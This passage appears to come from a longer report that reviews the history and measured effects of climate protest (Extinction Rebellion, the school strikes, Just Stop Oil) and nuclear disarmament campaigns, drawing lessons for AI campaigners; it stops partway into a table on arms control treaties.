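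### The school strikes

The school strikes grew much larger over the same months, with almost none of XR's organisational structure. In March 2019, seven months after Greta Thunberg began striking alone, more than two million young people walked out of school. That September, the organisers counted over seven million people, while researchers estimated about six million.

Joining the school strikes was easy. A pupil could strike by missing a day of school, with friends and usually without breaking any law that would bring out the police. Strikers did not need training or a lawyer, and latecomers could join the next Friday's protest. One older XR defendant said that retired people should take the risk of arrest because a criminal record would be too damaging for schoolchildren.

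An estimated 170,000 people in New Zealand, 3.5% of the population, joined the climate strike on 27 September 2019. Greenpeace New Zealand announced that this was "enough to change our world". But the strikers were not trying to bring down their government, so it is unclear what the 3.5% rule would have predicted.

### Two rebellions in 2019

In November 2018, XR blocked five London bridges. Extinction Rebellion NYC's *RESPONSE TO XR UK’S ‘WE QUIT’ ANNOUNCEMENT* (2023) credits the action with helping to raise awareness of the crisis. The following April, thousands of people occupied Parliament Square, Marble Arch, Oxford Circus and Waterloo Bridge. The protests lasted about two weeks, and activists in at least 34 other countries held protests at the same time. Police arrested 1,076 people a total of 1,148 times. Parliament declared a climate emergency in May, though the timing alone doesn't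 show how much XR contributed to that decision.

In October XR returned to London in larger numbers. Nearly a third of the people surveyed had also been there in April, and 85% belonged to a local group. On 17 October activists stopped an Underground train at Canning Town in east London during the morning rush hour, and angry commuters dragged a protester off the roof. People inside and outside the movement condemned the action. Letting small groups act independently had allowed XR to spread quickly, but it also left organisers with no reliable way to prevent a protest that many members thought was a mistake.

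Hallam had hoped the police would collapse under the strain, but they did not. In October they brought in officers from 38 other forces, according to Police Professional's *£37 million cost of Extinction Rebellion protests a ‘horrendous strain’*. The table includes later figures from West's *Extinction Rebellion* and Big Issue's *Policing Extinction Rebellion protests cost the Met over £10million*.

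| London protest | Arrests | Cost of policing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 1,148 | £16 million |
| October 2019 | 1,828 | about £21 million |
| August and September 2021 | more than 500 | £18.1 million |
| April 2022 | 214 | more than £10 million |

Arrests fell by 88% between October 2019 and April 2022, while the cost of policing only halved. XR could still make the police spend heavily, but ministers used that expense to argue for tougher laws. In October 2020 the home secretary, Priti Patel, commissioned a report on protest from the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. *Getting the balance right* noted that the two 2019 protests had cost more than twice the annual budget of London's violent crime taskforce. It gave qualified support to five changes in the law that the Home Office had proposed.

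### The pandemic and "We quit"

Extinction Rebellion (XR) depended on crowds, so the 2020 lockdowns stopped its growth. It returned to the streets in 2021 and 2022, but with far fewer arrests. On New Year's Eve 2022, Extinction Rebellion UK published *WE QUIT*, a statement announcing a temporary move away from public disruption as a primary tactic. The group promised to put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks", and said that emissions were still rising and very little had changed.

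XR aimed to bring 100,000 people to Parliament for the Big One in April 2023. Its organisers worked with the police, and they held talks and picketed government departments instead of organising blockades. They counted 60,000 people, fewer than the target but many more than XR had ever attracted to a blockade. Waging Nonviolence (2023) called the press coverage "virtually non-existent" and saw no change in government policy. A later study of British newspapers, which Carvalho and Gardner cite, found that the change of tactics had not brought XR more favourable coverage.

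### Just Stop Oil and the courts

Some activists drew the opposite conclusion and became more disruptive. Insulate Britain blocked motorways in 2021. Just Stop Oil, which Hallam also helped to found, began blockading oil terminals in spring 2022 and demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. That October two of its supporters threw soup over the glass protecting Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, and in November others climbed gantries above the M25, the motorway around London. Unlike XR, Just Stop Oil had an openly centralised leadership, and it recruited mainly people in the climate movement who were already willing to take disruptive action.

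By then, Parliament had begun to change the law. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 put the old offence of public nuisance into statute, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The Public Order Act 2023 created new offences, including interfering with major roads, railways and other infrastructure, and "locking on", which means attaching oneself to a person, object or building to cause serious disruption.

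Most people charged over the April 2019 protests received a conditional discharge, which carries no punishment unless the person offends again within a set time. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Hallam to five years in prison and four other activists to four years each for conspiring to cause a public nuisance on the M25. They had spoken on a video call to recruit volunteers for the gantry protest. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal reduced Hallam's sentence to four years and shortened those of five other climate activists, but rejected the appeals of ten more.

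Later that month Just Stop Oil announced it would end direct action after a last march in April. It claimed success because the Labour government elected in 2024 had promised not to issue licences for new oil and gas fields. It also had practical reasons to stop, since several of its organisers were in prison.

XR was still active in 2026. In its account of February's AI march in London, Extinction Rebellion UK encouraged readers to find local groups organising nonviolent direct action and said it would join a march against social division the following month. AI campaigners in Britain who copied the 2019 blockades would now risk much heavier sentences than XR's first recruits did.

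### Why did XR decline?

The number of XR chapters in the UK fell from 420 in June 2021 to 230 in May 2024. XR seems to have removed inactive groups from its lists, which may account for some of that drop. The fall in arrests is stronger evidence of decline, although XR chose to make its April 2022 protest less disruptive.

Tougher laws came too late to explain the first part of the decline. Arrests had already dropped by more than two-thirds by the late summer of 2021, before Parliament passed either act. The pandemic fits the timing better. The new laws and long sentences probably did more to prevent a recovery than to start the decline, and they seriously hurt Just Stop Oil, which depended on a small number of committed people.

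Fatigue may also have contributed to XR's decline. The climate researcher Capstick, who took part in the Big One, blames the pandemic and efforts to suppress dissent, but also the "confusion and fatigue" that followed XR's early successes. A veteran activist writing in The Conversation says that such movements rarely last more than a few years, even when their cause remains urgent. Mass arrest may wear people out faster than marching. Someone who has been through arrest, months of waiting and a court hearing may not want to repeat it, so organisers must keep finding new volunteers. XR expected burnout and held sessions where members could talk about grief and exhaustion, but these sessions could not remove the legal burden.

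The evidence that public annoyance caused XR's decline is mixed. XR spokeswoman Marijn van de Geer agreed in a television interview that its tactics had alienated the public, according to The Canary. But annoyance cannot be the whole explanation, because when XR stopped blocking roads, attendance rose but it lost most of its press coverage. After 2019, its organisers rarely managed to get into the news without irritating people.

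Early success may have weakened XR too. Once Parliament had declared an emergency, the group's remaining demands were much harder to meet, and people who had wanted the issue taken seriously could feel their work was done. XR's complaint that "very little has changed" suggests its core members disagreed. By 2022, people in Britain were also worrying about energy bills and the war in Ukraine. XR hoped that several crises at once would bring campaigns together, but these crises may have left people with less time and attention for the climate.

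The pandemic best explains why XR halted so suddenly, and the strain of mass arrests plausibly explains why it could not simply start again. Hallam's plan needed each protest to be bigger than the last until the government gave way, but XR managed this only until October 2019.

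## Did climate protest change opinion, votes or policy?

The protests of 2019 probably made more people in Britain worry about the environment, and the school strikes seem to have won votes for the Greens in Germany. The evidence that protest changed laws is much weaker. When Extinction Rebellion (XR) gave up disruption at the end of 2022, it said very little had changed, which was too gloomy about public opinion.

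### Why the effects are hard to measure

Protest usually grows when people are already becoming more concerned. When the two rise together, protest may have increased concern, concern may have led more people to protest, or something else, such as a heatwave or a frightening scientific report, may have caused both.

The share of British people who named the environment among the country's top three issues rose from 17% before XR's April 2019 protests in London to 29% straight afterwards, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has a reason to credit XR. Carbon Brief notes that the same few days also brought a major BBC documentary on climate change, presented by David Attenborough, and a visit by Greta Thunberg. The Week's *Climate change could end human race, say majority of Brits* also notes a lull in the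 Brexit crisis, and British newspapers mentioned climate change more often that month than ever before. Polling before and after the protests cannot separate these causes.

Researchers have several ways to address this problem, each with a weakness. Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly, so a change in opinion cannot come from a different mix of respondents, but events other than the protest may have caused it. In randomised experiments, researchers randomly choose who sees a report about a protest. This gives good evidence of the report's effect, but reading one article is very different from living through weeks of news and argument.

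Natural experiments rely on chance events that made protests bigger in some places than in others. Heavy rain, for example, keeps people at home. If places where it rained on the day of a protest later vote differently from similar places that stayed dry, the protest probably caused the difference.

### Extinction Rebellion and public opinion

*Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) combined a panel survey with an experiment. A polling company questioned 832 British adults around the start of the April 2019 protests, 540 of them again during the protests and 442 in the weeks afterwards. Concern about the environment rose, and people became slightly more divided over activism but not over the environment.

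The experiment involved 1,441 other people and took place early in the protests, when many of them had not yet seen any coverage. Some watched a BBC news report, some read a Daily Mail article and some watched a video made by XR. Only XR's video made people more dissatisfied with what the government was doing. The BBC report and XR's video raised support for environmental activism, while the Daily Mail article lowered it. Outside the experiment, most people heard about XR's tactics from sources other than XR.

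Kenward took part in the protests and helped design the study as a member of XR, which also commissioned the data collection. He and Brick published most of their analysis plan before looking at the results, which made it harder to select only favourable ones. But almost half of the panel had dropped out by the last round. The protests had hardly any effect on whether people thought ordinary citizens could bring about change.

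Kountouris and Williams, in *Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (2022), used a large household survey that happened to be under way when XR protested in April 2019. People interviewed after the protests were less likely than those interviewed before them to oppose environmental policies and greener behaviour, but were also less willing to pay extra for environmentally friendly goods. Some may have accepted XR's argument that governments, not shoppers, should solve the problem.

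Kountouris and Williams found no change in how severe or how close people thought environmental crises were. This is disappointing for a group whose first demand was to "tell the truth" about an emergency. People seem to have paid more attention to the subject without becoming more alarmed about the facts.

### School strikes and German votes

The best evidence on votes comes from Germany, where most of the school strikers were too young to vote. In *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024) examined whether adults turned to the Greens where more young people had protested. They listed 3,906 climate protests held in 2019 and used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each county had taken part, based on how many more than usual had travelled to a place with a protest that day. They compared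 these estimates with the change in the Green vote across 960 county results in European, state and federal elections.

The Greens gained an extra 0.76 percentage points, or about one more voter in 130, in counties where protest participation was one standard deviation higher. The party had averaged 15.4% in the previous elections. Turnout hardly changed, so the Greens mostly took these votes from other large parties.

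The researchers found no sign that counties with many protesters were already turning Green before the strikes. They also used rainfall on 15 March 2019, the first global strike day, as a natural experiment. This gave a smaller gain of 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.85, which barely excludes zero. A simpler calculation from the same rainfall data gave a much larger estimate that was not statistically significant. The strikes probably helped the Greens, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

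Children may have changed their parents' minds. In a survey of 76,563 people, those living with children under 18 became more likely to switch to the Greens as local protests grew, but people without children at home did not. Local newspapers also published about 9% more articles on climate change where protest was one standard deviation higher, and Green members of parliament posted about it more often.

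During 2019, the share of Germans who named the environment as one of the country's most pressing problems rose from around 10% to almost 60%. Comparing counties cannot show how much of this rise the strikes caused, because national news reached people everywhere, so the county results may miss the strikes' largest effect. The results may also not apply to other countries, because Germany's proportional voting system lets smaller parties turn extra votes into seats and the Greens were already well organised in many cities.

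### What British politicians said

British MPs responded to the school strikes mainly on Twitter. Between June 2017 and December 2019, the 553 MPs with active accounts posted 15,182 tweets about climate change and gave 1,774 House of Commons speeches that mentioned it. On the day of a strike in their own constituency, MPs posted an average of about 0.2 more climate tweets than they otherwise would have. The effect weakened over the following days.

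Local strikes had no measurable effect on what MPs said in Parliament, even in two debates in October 2019 prompted by environmental petitions that more than 100,000 people had signed. Tweeting takes an MP almost no effort, whereas time to speak in the Commons is limited. MPs mentioned climate change there more than three times as often in 2019 as in the two previous years, but protests in their own constituencies do not explain the increase. As in Germany, national protests could have influenced all MPs at once.

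More talk about climate change did not always mean more support for action. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science found that arguments for delay or denial also became more common in British politics, often in response to pro-climate arguments. Politicians increasingly called for delay rather than denying the science.

### Do disruptive tactics turn people against the cause?

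The main evidence of a backlash comes from a 2020 paper by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff. In six experiments, they showed people accounts of protesters who used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking highways or damaging property. People supported a movement less when its members used extreme tactics, and in five of the experiments they also supported its cause less. They tended to see extreme tactics as immoral and felt they had less in common with protesters who used them. Kenward and Brick cite this work as evidence that activists face a dilemma, because extreme protest attracts more attention but can reduce support.

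Research on climate protest has mostly found less damage. Bugden (2020), in *Does Climate Protest Work?*, gave 1,421 people descriptions of different protests. Peaceful marches increased support for the climate movement among Democrats and independents, while civil disobedience increased it only among Democrats. Neither affected Republicans or turned any group against the movement. Only the people most certain that humans cause climate change responded. Protest seems to have strengthened support among people who already accepted the science, the same people XR recruited.

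Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports similar results from experiments by Nylund and colleagues. They asked 178 psychology students in Australia and 511 people in the UK to read about either a peaceful rally or activists blockading and spray-painting property. Reading about the disruptive protest could turn people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action.

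Researchers have also tested how people respond to news articles about real disruptive protests in Britain. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports only weak effects from reading one article, and leaves open whether many such effects would add up or fade over time. According to CECE's *How Effective are Climate Protests at Swaying Policy* (2023), a 2023 Nature article by Dana Fisher, Oscar Berglund and Colin Davis concluded that disruption does not seem to reduce concern about climate change or support for climate policy.

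Several studies with different designs have found no backlash against the climate cause, although they could have missed one, especially the study of 178 students. Kenward and Brick suggest that people are more tolerant of disruption when they think ordinary politics has failed. Many people also had settled views on climate change by 2019, so an annoying protest was unlikely to change them. Views on AI may be less settled, in which case an unpopular protest could do more harm to the cause.

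Even without a backlash, protesters may have to choose between being noticed and being liked. *The power of protest in the media* (Scheuch, Ortiz and Shreedhar, 2024) found that British news outlets gave more coverage to climate protests aimed at industry, but more favourable coverage to those aimed at the public. Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics* advises activists not to pursue attention alone, because journalists and the public are more likely to discuss the issue itself when they see a protest as legitimate. *Do Words Matter?* (Testori, 2026) found that both tactics and media framing were related to people's opinions of climate activism. Those opinions were also related to whether people would support climate action at a cost to themselves.

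### When does a radical flank help?

A disliked group can still help its cause by making other groups look reasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's most confrontational groups raise or lower support for its moderate groups. Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites his study of donations to seven large US civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 as evidence that radical action helped the moderates.

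In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate. They found that people supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical group in the same movement. The radical group's tactics made the difference, rather than how far-reaching its demands were. The moderate group did and said the same things in every version, but looked less extreme by comparison. These results are compatible with those of the backlash experiments, which two of the three researchers also worked on, because a radical group can lose support for itself while gaining it for a more moderate one.

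Social Change Lab looked for this effect outside the laboratory when Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. In surveys before and after the protests, support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more strongly with Friends of the Earth. In an article carried by Vote Earth Now, Social Change Lab's founder, James Ozden, compares the effect to "a good-cop, bad-cop approach".

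In the same surveys, among people who had felt little connection with moderate climate groups, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Protest movements* doubts that surveys taken around a protest can measure its effect. People may give the answers they think researchers want, and those who have noticed the protest may do so more than others. This bias could matter for a rise as small as 2.6 points.

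Insulate Britain, which blocked motorways in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, is probably the clearest British case of a positive effect on policy. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the public disliked the roadblocks but that they drew a great deal of attention to home insulation. More moderate groups then made progress, and policy changed. Insulate Britain itself said its direct action had failed to achieve its goals.

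Rising energy prices are another explanation, because they gave households and ministers a strong reason to care about insulation in the same period. Social Change Lab also tends to see protest as useful. Even so, Insulate Britain had advantages many radical groups lack. It made one practical demand, and established organisations already working on insulation could talk to ministers without defending the roadblocks.

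Radical groups are more likely to harm their cause when they use violence, because people may then blame the whole movement. They can also harm it when the public does not distinguish them from moderates, or when no moderate group is ready to benefit from the attention.

### The UK's climate decisions of 2019 and 2020

Burgess (2021), in *Grassroots Campaigns Can Influence Climate Policy. Here's How Extinction Rebellion Did It*, credits the 2019 protests with influencing climate policy. Within about two months of the April occupation, Parliament had declared a climate emergency, the UK had adopted a net-zero target, and parliamentary committees had announced a citizens' assembly. These steps closely resembled Extinction Rebellion's three demands, but much of the work behind them had begun earlier.

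| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The Climate Change Act requires an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 and sets up an independent advisory body, the Committee on Climate Change |
| 15 October 2018 | After the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, ministers ask the committee when the UK should reach net zero |
| 31 October 2018 | XR holds its first protest outside Parliament |
| April 2019 | XR occupies several sites in central London |
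| 1 May 2019 | The House of Commons declares a climate emergency |
| 2 May 2019 | The committee recommends net zero by 2050 |
| June 2019 | The 2050 target becomes law; six Commons committees announce Climate Assembly UK |
| January to May 2020 | The assembly meets |

XR's strongest claim to credit is for the emergency declaration. The Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, introduced the motion days after the occupation ended and cited an "unprecedented upsurge of climate activism". The Week called it a direct result of the protests. But the motion did not bind the government, and some local councils had already made similar declarations.

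The net-zero law had much greater practical force, but XR contributed less to it. Ministers had asked for advice on the target two weeks before XR's first protest, and they adopted the date their advisers recommended, which was 25 years later than the one XR wanted. Without the protests, the government might plausibly have taken longer to accept the advice or faced more opposition in Parliament, but nobody can test this. Kenward and Brick think the protests strengthened environmental attitudes but conclude that the protests did not lead to better environmental policy.

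Climate Assembly UK is mixed evidence of XR's influence on policy. It brought together just over 100 people, selected to reflect the population, to discuss how the country should reach net zero by 2050. XR had made the idea of a citizens' assembly on climate much better known in Britain, but Ireland had already held one that discussed climate change, and two Commons committees had commissioned one on social care in 2018. Climate Assembly UK could only advise, although XR had demanded an assembly that would make the decisions itself.

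Labour's later promise to end new oil and gas licences raises the same difficulty, because Just Stop Oil had demanded this but so had other environmental groups. Fisher told Vote Earth Now that governments repress activists when their activism is starting to work, and interpreted the jail terms for Just Stop Oil's members as an example. But governments may also punish protesters because voters dislike them, so harsh sentences are poor evidence of success.

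### How good is the evidence?

*Do protests work?*, by Dickens, examines whether the best studies support the conclusions of a 2022 review by Social Change Lab. Dickens donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and says he would prefer to find that protests work. He left out laboratory experiments and gave no weight to studies that only compare places with more and less protest, because no statistical adjustment can fully show whether the protest or the support came first. That left five natural experiments, all from the United States, most of which used differences in turnout caused by rain.

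One of the five studies concerns the environment. It compared counties where it rained on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, with counties where it did not. In later surveys, people from the drier counties were about 0.9 points more favourable to environmental protection, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among people who were under 20 on that first Earth Day, the difference was 1.7 points and statistically significant. Rain that day also predicted more birth defects a decade later, while rain on other days did not.

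Dickens rates this study highly, but its result on birth defects is puzzling. The obvious way for protest to reduce birth defects is by reducing pollution, yet only one of the five pollutants the researchers checked had clearly changed, and Dickens thinks that result may be a false positive.

He was stricter about the study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, which he left out of his main calculation. Rain in several periods without major protests also seemed to predict the election result, so something other than protest may explain the pattern. For the remaining nonviolent protests, he estimated an effect on votes of about 1.6 percentage points, though he had to use attitudes in place of votes for Earth Day. To allow for unpublished null results, he then added one imaginary study with no effect for each real one, which halved the estimate to 0.8 points and left it barely significant.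 Violent protests in the 1960s instead reduced support among white voters by about 5.6 points.

Dickens is 90% confident that protests work "in certain contexts". He thought Social Change Lab's conclusions were broadly right, although its review sometimes treated weak studies as proof of cause. The table compares Social Change Lab's ratings with those in a review of 50 articles on climate activism. Yale's climate communication programme summarised that review, and a forum user, relianceschool, reposted the summary.

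| Effect of protest on | Social Change Lab's confidence, all movements | Review of 50 articles on climate activism |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Medium | Strong evidence |
| Media coverage and public debate | Medium | Strong evidence |
| Voting | Medium | Moderate evidence |
| Policymakers | Low for their beliefs | Moderate evidence for their attention |
| Policy | Low, with mixed evidence | More research needed |

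Both reviews report the least confidence in protest's effect on policy, which campaigners most want to change. Dickens could not settle the question either, because none of his five studies directly tested whether protest had changed a law.

In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) studied 14 movements from 2017 to 2022, including environmental ones. The protests generated a lot of online activity but had little effect on opinion or voting. The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after police killed George Floyd. Dickens's estimates may therefore come from unusually successful protests.

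The protests he reviewed were also large and nationwide, and he thinks their goals cannot have been far outside what most people considered acceptable. He warns that the results may not apply to small protests or more radical demands. AI marches have so far drawn hundreds of people, and few of these studies provide much evidence about protests of that size.

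## What did the nuclear disarmament movements achieve, and how?

Campaigners against nuclear weapons have a better claim than climate protesters to have influenced governments, since treaties restricting the weapons followed two of their three main campaigns. But they never got everything they asked for, and historians disagree about how much credit they deserve for what they got. They also warned of human extinction decades before anyone campaigned about AI.

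### The campaign against nuclear testing, 1954 to 1963

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb were among the first to campaign about it. In November 1945 one of them, the Nobel laureate Harold Urey, appealed in the journal *Science* for the public to get involved. In 1946 Albert Einstein said that scientists had to take the facts of atomic energy to "the village square". This first wave of concern lasted only a few years. The sociologist Meyer writes in *How to Save the World* that people in the West then came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war.

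An accident revived the issue. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was outside the official danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. In Japan, a petition against nuclear weapons that began among housewives in Tokyo gathered more than 30 million signatures.

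In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They added that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". AI campaigners now cite Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in much the same way. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately from 1957.

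Most of the public argument was about a smaller danger, fallout, which is the radioactive dust that nuclear explosions throw high into the air. It can come down thousands of miles away. Scientists agreed that large doses of radiation cause cancer and genetic damage, but they couldn't measure the effect of very small doses, because a few extra cancers couldn't be detected among the many that occur anyway. Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, argued that small doses might do no harm at all. The chemist Linus Pauling and many geneticists assumed that harm rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe minimum. In 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis published evidence that leukaemia followed this pattern, but most of it came from people who had received much larger doses than anyone received from fallout.

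The two sides could also draw opposite conclusions from the same number. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that fallout gave each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. With about 3 billion people alive in 1960, that would mean:

3,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 30,000 deaths.

Defenders of testing could call the risk to any one person trivial, while Pauling's side could call the total risk unacceptable. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences partly supported both sides in 1956. It said that any dose to the reproductive organs could cause harmful mutations, but that Americans were receiving far more radiation from medical X-rays than from fallout. Researchers still argue about the effects of very small doses.

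Scientists showed that fallout was reaching people. In December 1958, a group of scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting children's milk teeth and testing them for strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body absorbs as if it were calcium. They eventually gathered about 300,000 teeth. Their first results, in 1961, showed that levels had risen during the early 1950s. The survey could not establish whether the strontium was harming the children.

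Two large organisations took up the cause. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in the United States in 1957, wanted all countries to stop testing. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded in 1958, wanted Britain to give up its own weapons whatever other countries did. CND's Easter marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston grew from a few thousand people to rallies of 100,000 or more in the early 1960s, by the organisers' estimates. SANE kept to lobbying and other conventional methods and left direct action to a separate group, the Committee for Non-Violent Action. Meyer says the leaders of SANE and the Committee hoped this division of labour would make both groups more effective. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban from more than 9,000 scientists. His campaigning later won him a second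 Nobel prize, for peace, according to New Kontinent's *We Need a New Peace Movement to Prevent Nuclear War*.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war, the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water. They failed to agree on a complete ban mainly because they could not settle how to verify it. Instruments could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but they could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept only three.

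The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China went on testing in the air. It did not slow the arms race. Meyer notes that the number of tests rose after 1963, since the superpowers moved them underground. CND did not achieve British nuclear disarmament either. The Labour Party voted for it in 1960 but reversed its decision a year later.

The treaty also removed much of the reason to protest. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer describes the euphoria, even among sceptical journalists, after the Senate approved it. People welcomed it as the first step towards ending the nuclear danger. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that many activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning and others joined the movement against the Vietnam War.

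### The Freeze and the European protests, 1979 to 1987

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983, and offered to negotiate with Moscow about such weapons. That month Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, spoke to a meeting of peace groups that wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. She told them most Americans would support this if the Soviet Union had to stop as well. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she had planned to add a second demand, for an end to military intervention abroad, but dropped it.

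Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. She told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to involve people. She thought campaigns against single weapons put most people off because they relied on technical arguments and asked only one side to give something up. She and a colleague planned to win over the peace groups first, then churches, unions and other large organisations, then the general public, and only then enter electoral politics.

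Impatient supporters in Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980. Such votes were only advisory, but one local organiser told WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that they were a "marvelous tool for educating people", because the campaign gave activists a reason to hold house meetings and make television advertisements. The table's figures come from Wittner and from The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, which presents the Freeze as a model for AI campaigners.

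| Date | Test of support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Ballot question in western Massachusetts | Won in 59 of 62 towns |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 in favour |
| 12 June 1982 | Rally in New York | Close to a million people, then the largest political rally in American history |
| Autumn 1982 | Referendums in 10 states, Washington DC and 37 cities and counties | Won in nine of the states and all but three of the other places |
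| 1983 | Average of five national polls | 72% for, 20% against |
| Spring 1983 | House of Representatives | Passed by 278 to 149 |
| 1983 | Senate | Defeated |

The autumn referendums covered about a third of American voters. By late 1983 the freeze had the endorsement of more than 370 city councils, the Catholic Church, most large Protestant churches and the main trade union federation. President Reagan unintentionally helped the campaign. His officials spoke of surviving a nuclear war, and one said everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around". The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (April 1982) gave the administration "ironic" credit for creating the conditions for a popular revolt.

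Public support for a freeze was much steadier than the importance people gave the issue. Polls found about 72% in favour in both 1982 and 1983. But when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem, the share naming nuclear war almost quadrupled between July and December 1983, to 24%, making it the most common answer. The Nation attributes the jump to *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States that about 100 million Americans watched that November. By that measure, the film had more effect than a year of campaigning, though a Freeze activist had run its publicity.

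The White House set up a group from several departments to counter the Freeze's influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". A year later he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a system to shoot down incoming missiles, which offered worried voters a different kind of protection.

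The campaign had less effect on Congress's spending. In December 1982 Congress held up money for the MX, a new long-range missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first time a modern president had lost a vote on a major weapon. But in May 1983 the House both passed the freeze resolution and voted to release MX money. The resolution was not binding, so members could support it without giving up a weapon.

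Every leading Democratic candidate for president in 1984 endorsed a freeze. Reagan did not, and he won 49 states, so his victory looked like a rejection of the Freeze too. Randy Kehler, the movement's national coordinator, later regretted its alliance with politicians who had joined mainly because they disliked Reagan. Truthout's *Reviving the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* similarly argues that some politicians introduced the proposal in Congress before campaigners had fully mobilised the public. Press coverage had already fallen sharply after 1983. In 1987 the Freeze merged with SANE.

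In Europe, the protests were mainly about the new missiles. Inkstick's *Strangelove Days* says the American campaign drew inspiration from European Nuclear Disarmament, a network that opposed the missiles across the continent. In September 1981 a group of women walked from Cardiff to Greenham Common, an air base in southern England where NATO planned to put 96 of the missiles, and set up a camp that lasted 19 years. About 30,000 women joined hands around the base in December 1982. In October 1983 well over a million people marched in West European cities, but NATO went ahead with its plan, and the missiles arrived at Greenham Common that November.

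Four years later Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished the missiles at Greenham along with every other American and Soviet land-based missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side sent inspectors to the other's bases.

### A ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined

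The campaign for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons grew out of frustration among countries without nuclear weapons, rather than from an accident or a new missile. These countries complained that the nuclear powers were not negotiating disarmament, even though they had promised to in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. From 2013 several of these governments held conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, where doctors and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of hundreds of groups founded in 2007, wanted a complete ban, which supporters could adopt even if the nuclear powers stayed away.

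The nuclear powers did stay away, but in July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the treaty, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty came into force in 2021, but Wittner (2023) notes in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* that all nine nuclear-armed states have refused to sign it. ICAN never drew crowds like those of 1982, so it has not collapsed as the Freeze did.

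Supporters hope the treaty will make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical ones. The Nation's *We Must Continue Fighting for the Impossible* calls it a "moral document" and describes activists pressing investors to stop funding nuclear weapons, as climate campaigners do with fossil fuels. Stigma may take decades to work, but so far the treaty has not removed any warheads. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, refused to join.

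### Arms control in 2026

Many of the treaties that followed these campaigns have lapsed.

| Treaty | What it did | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Banned tests in the air, in space and under water | In force |
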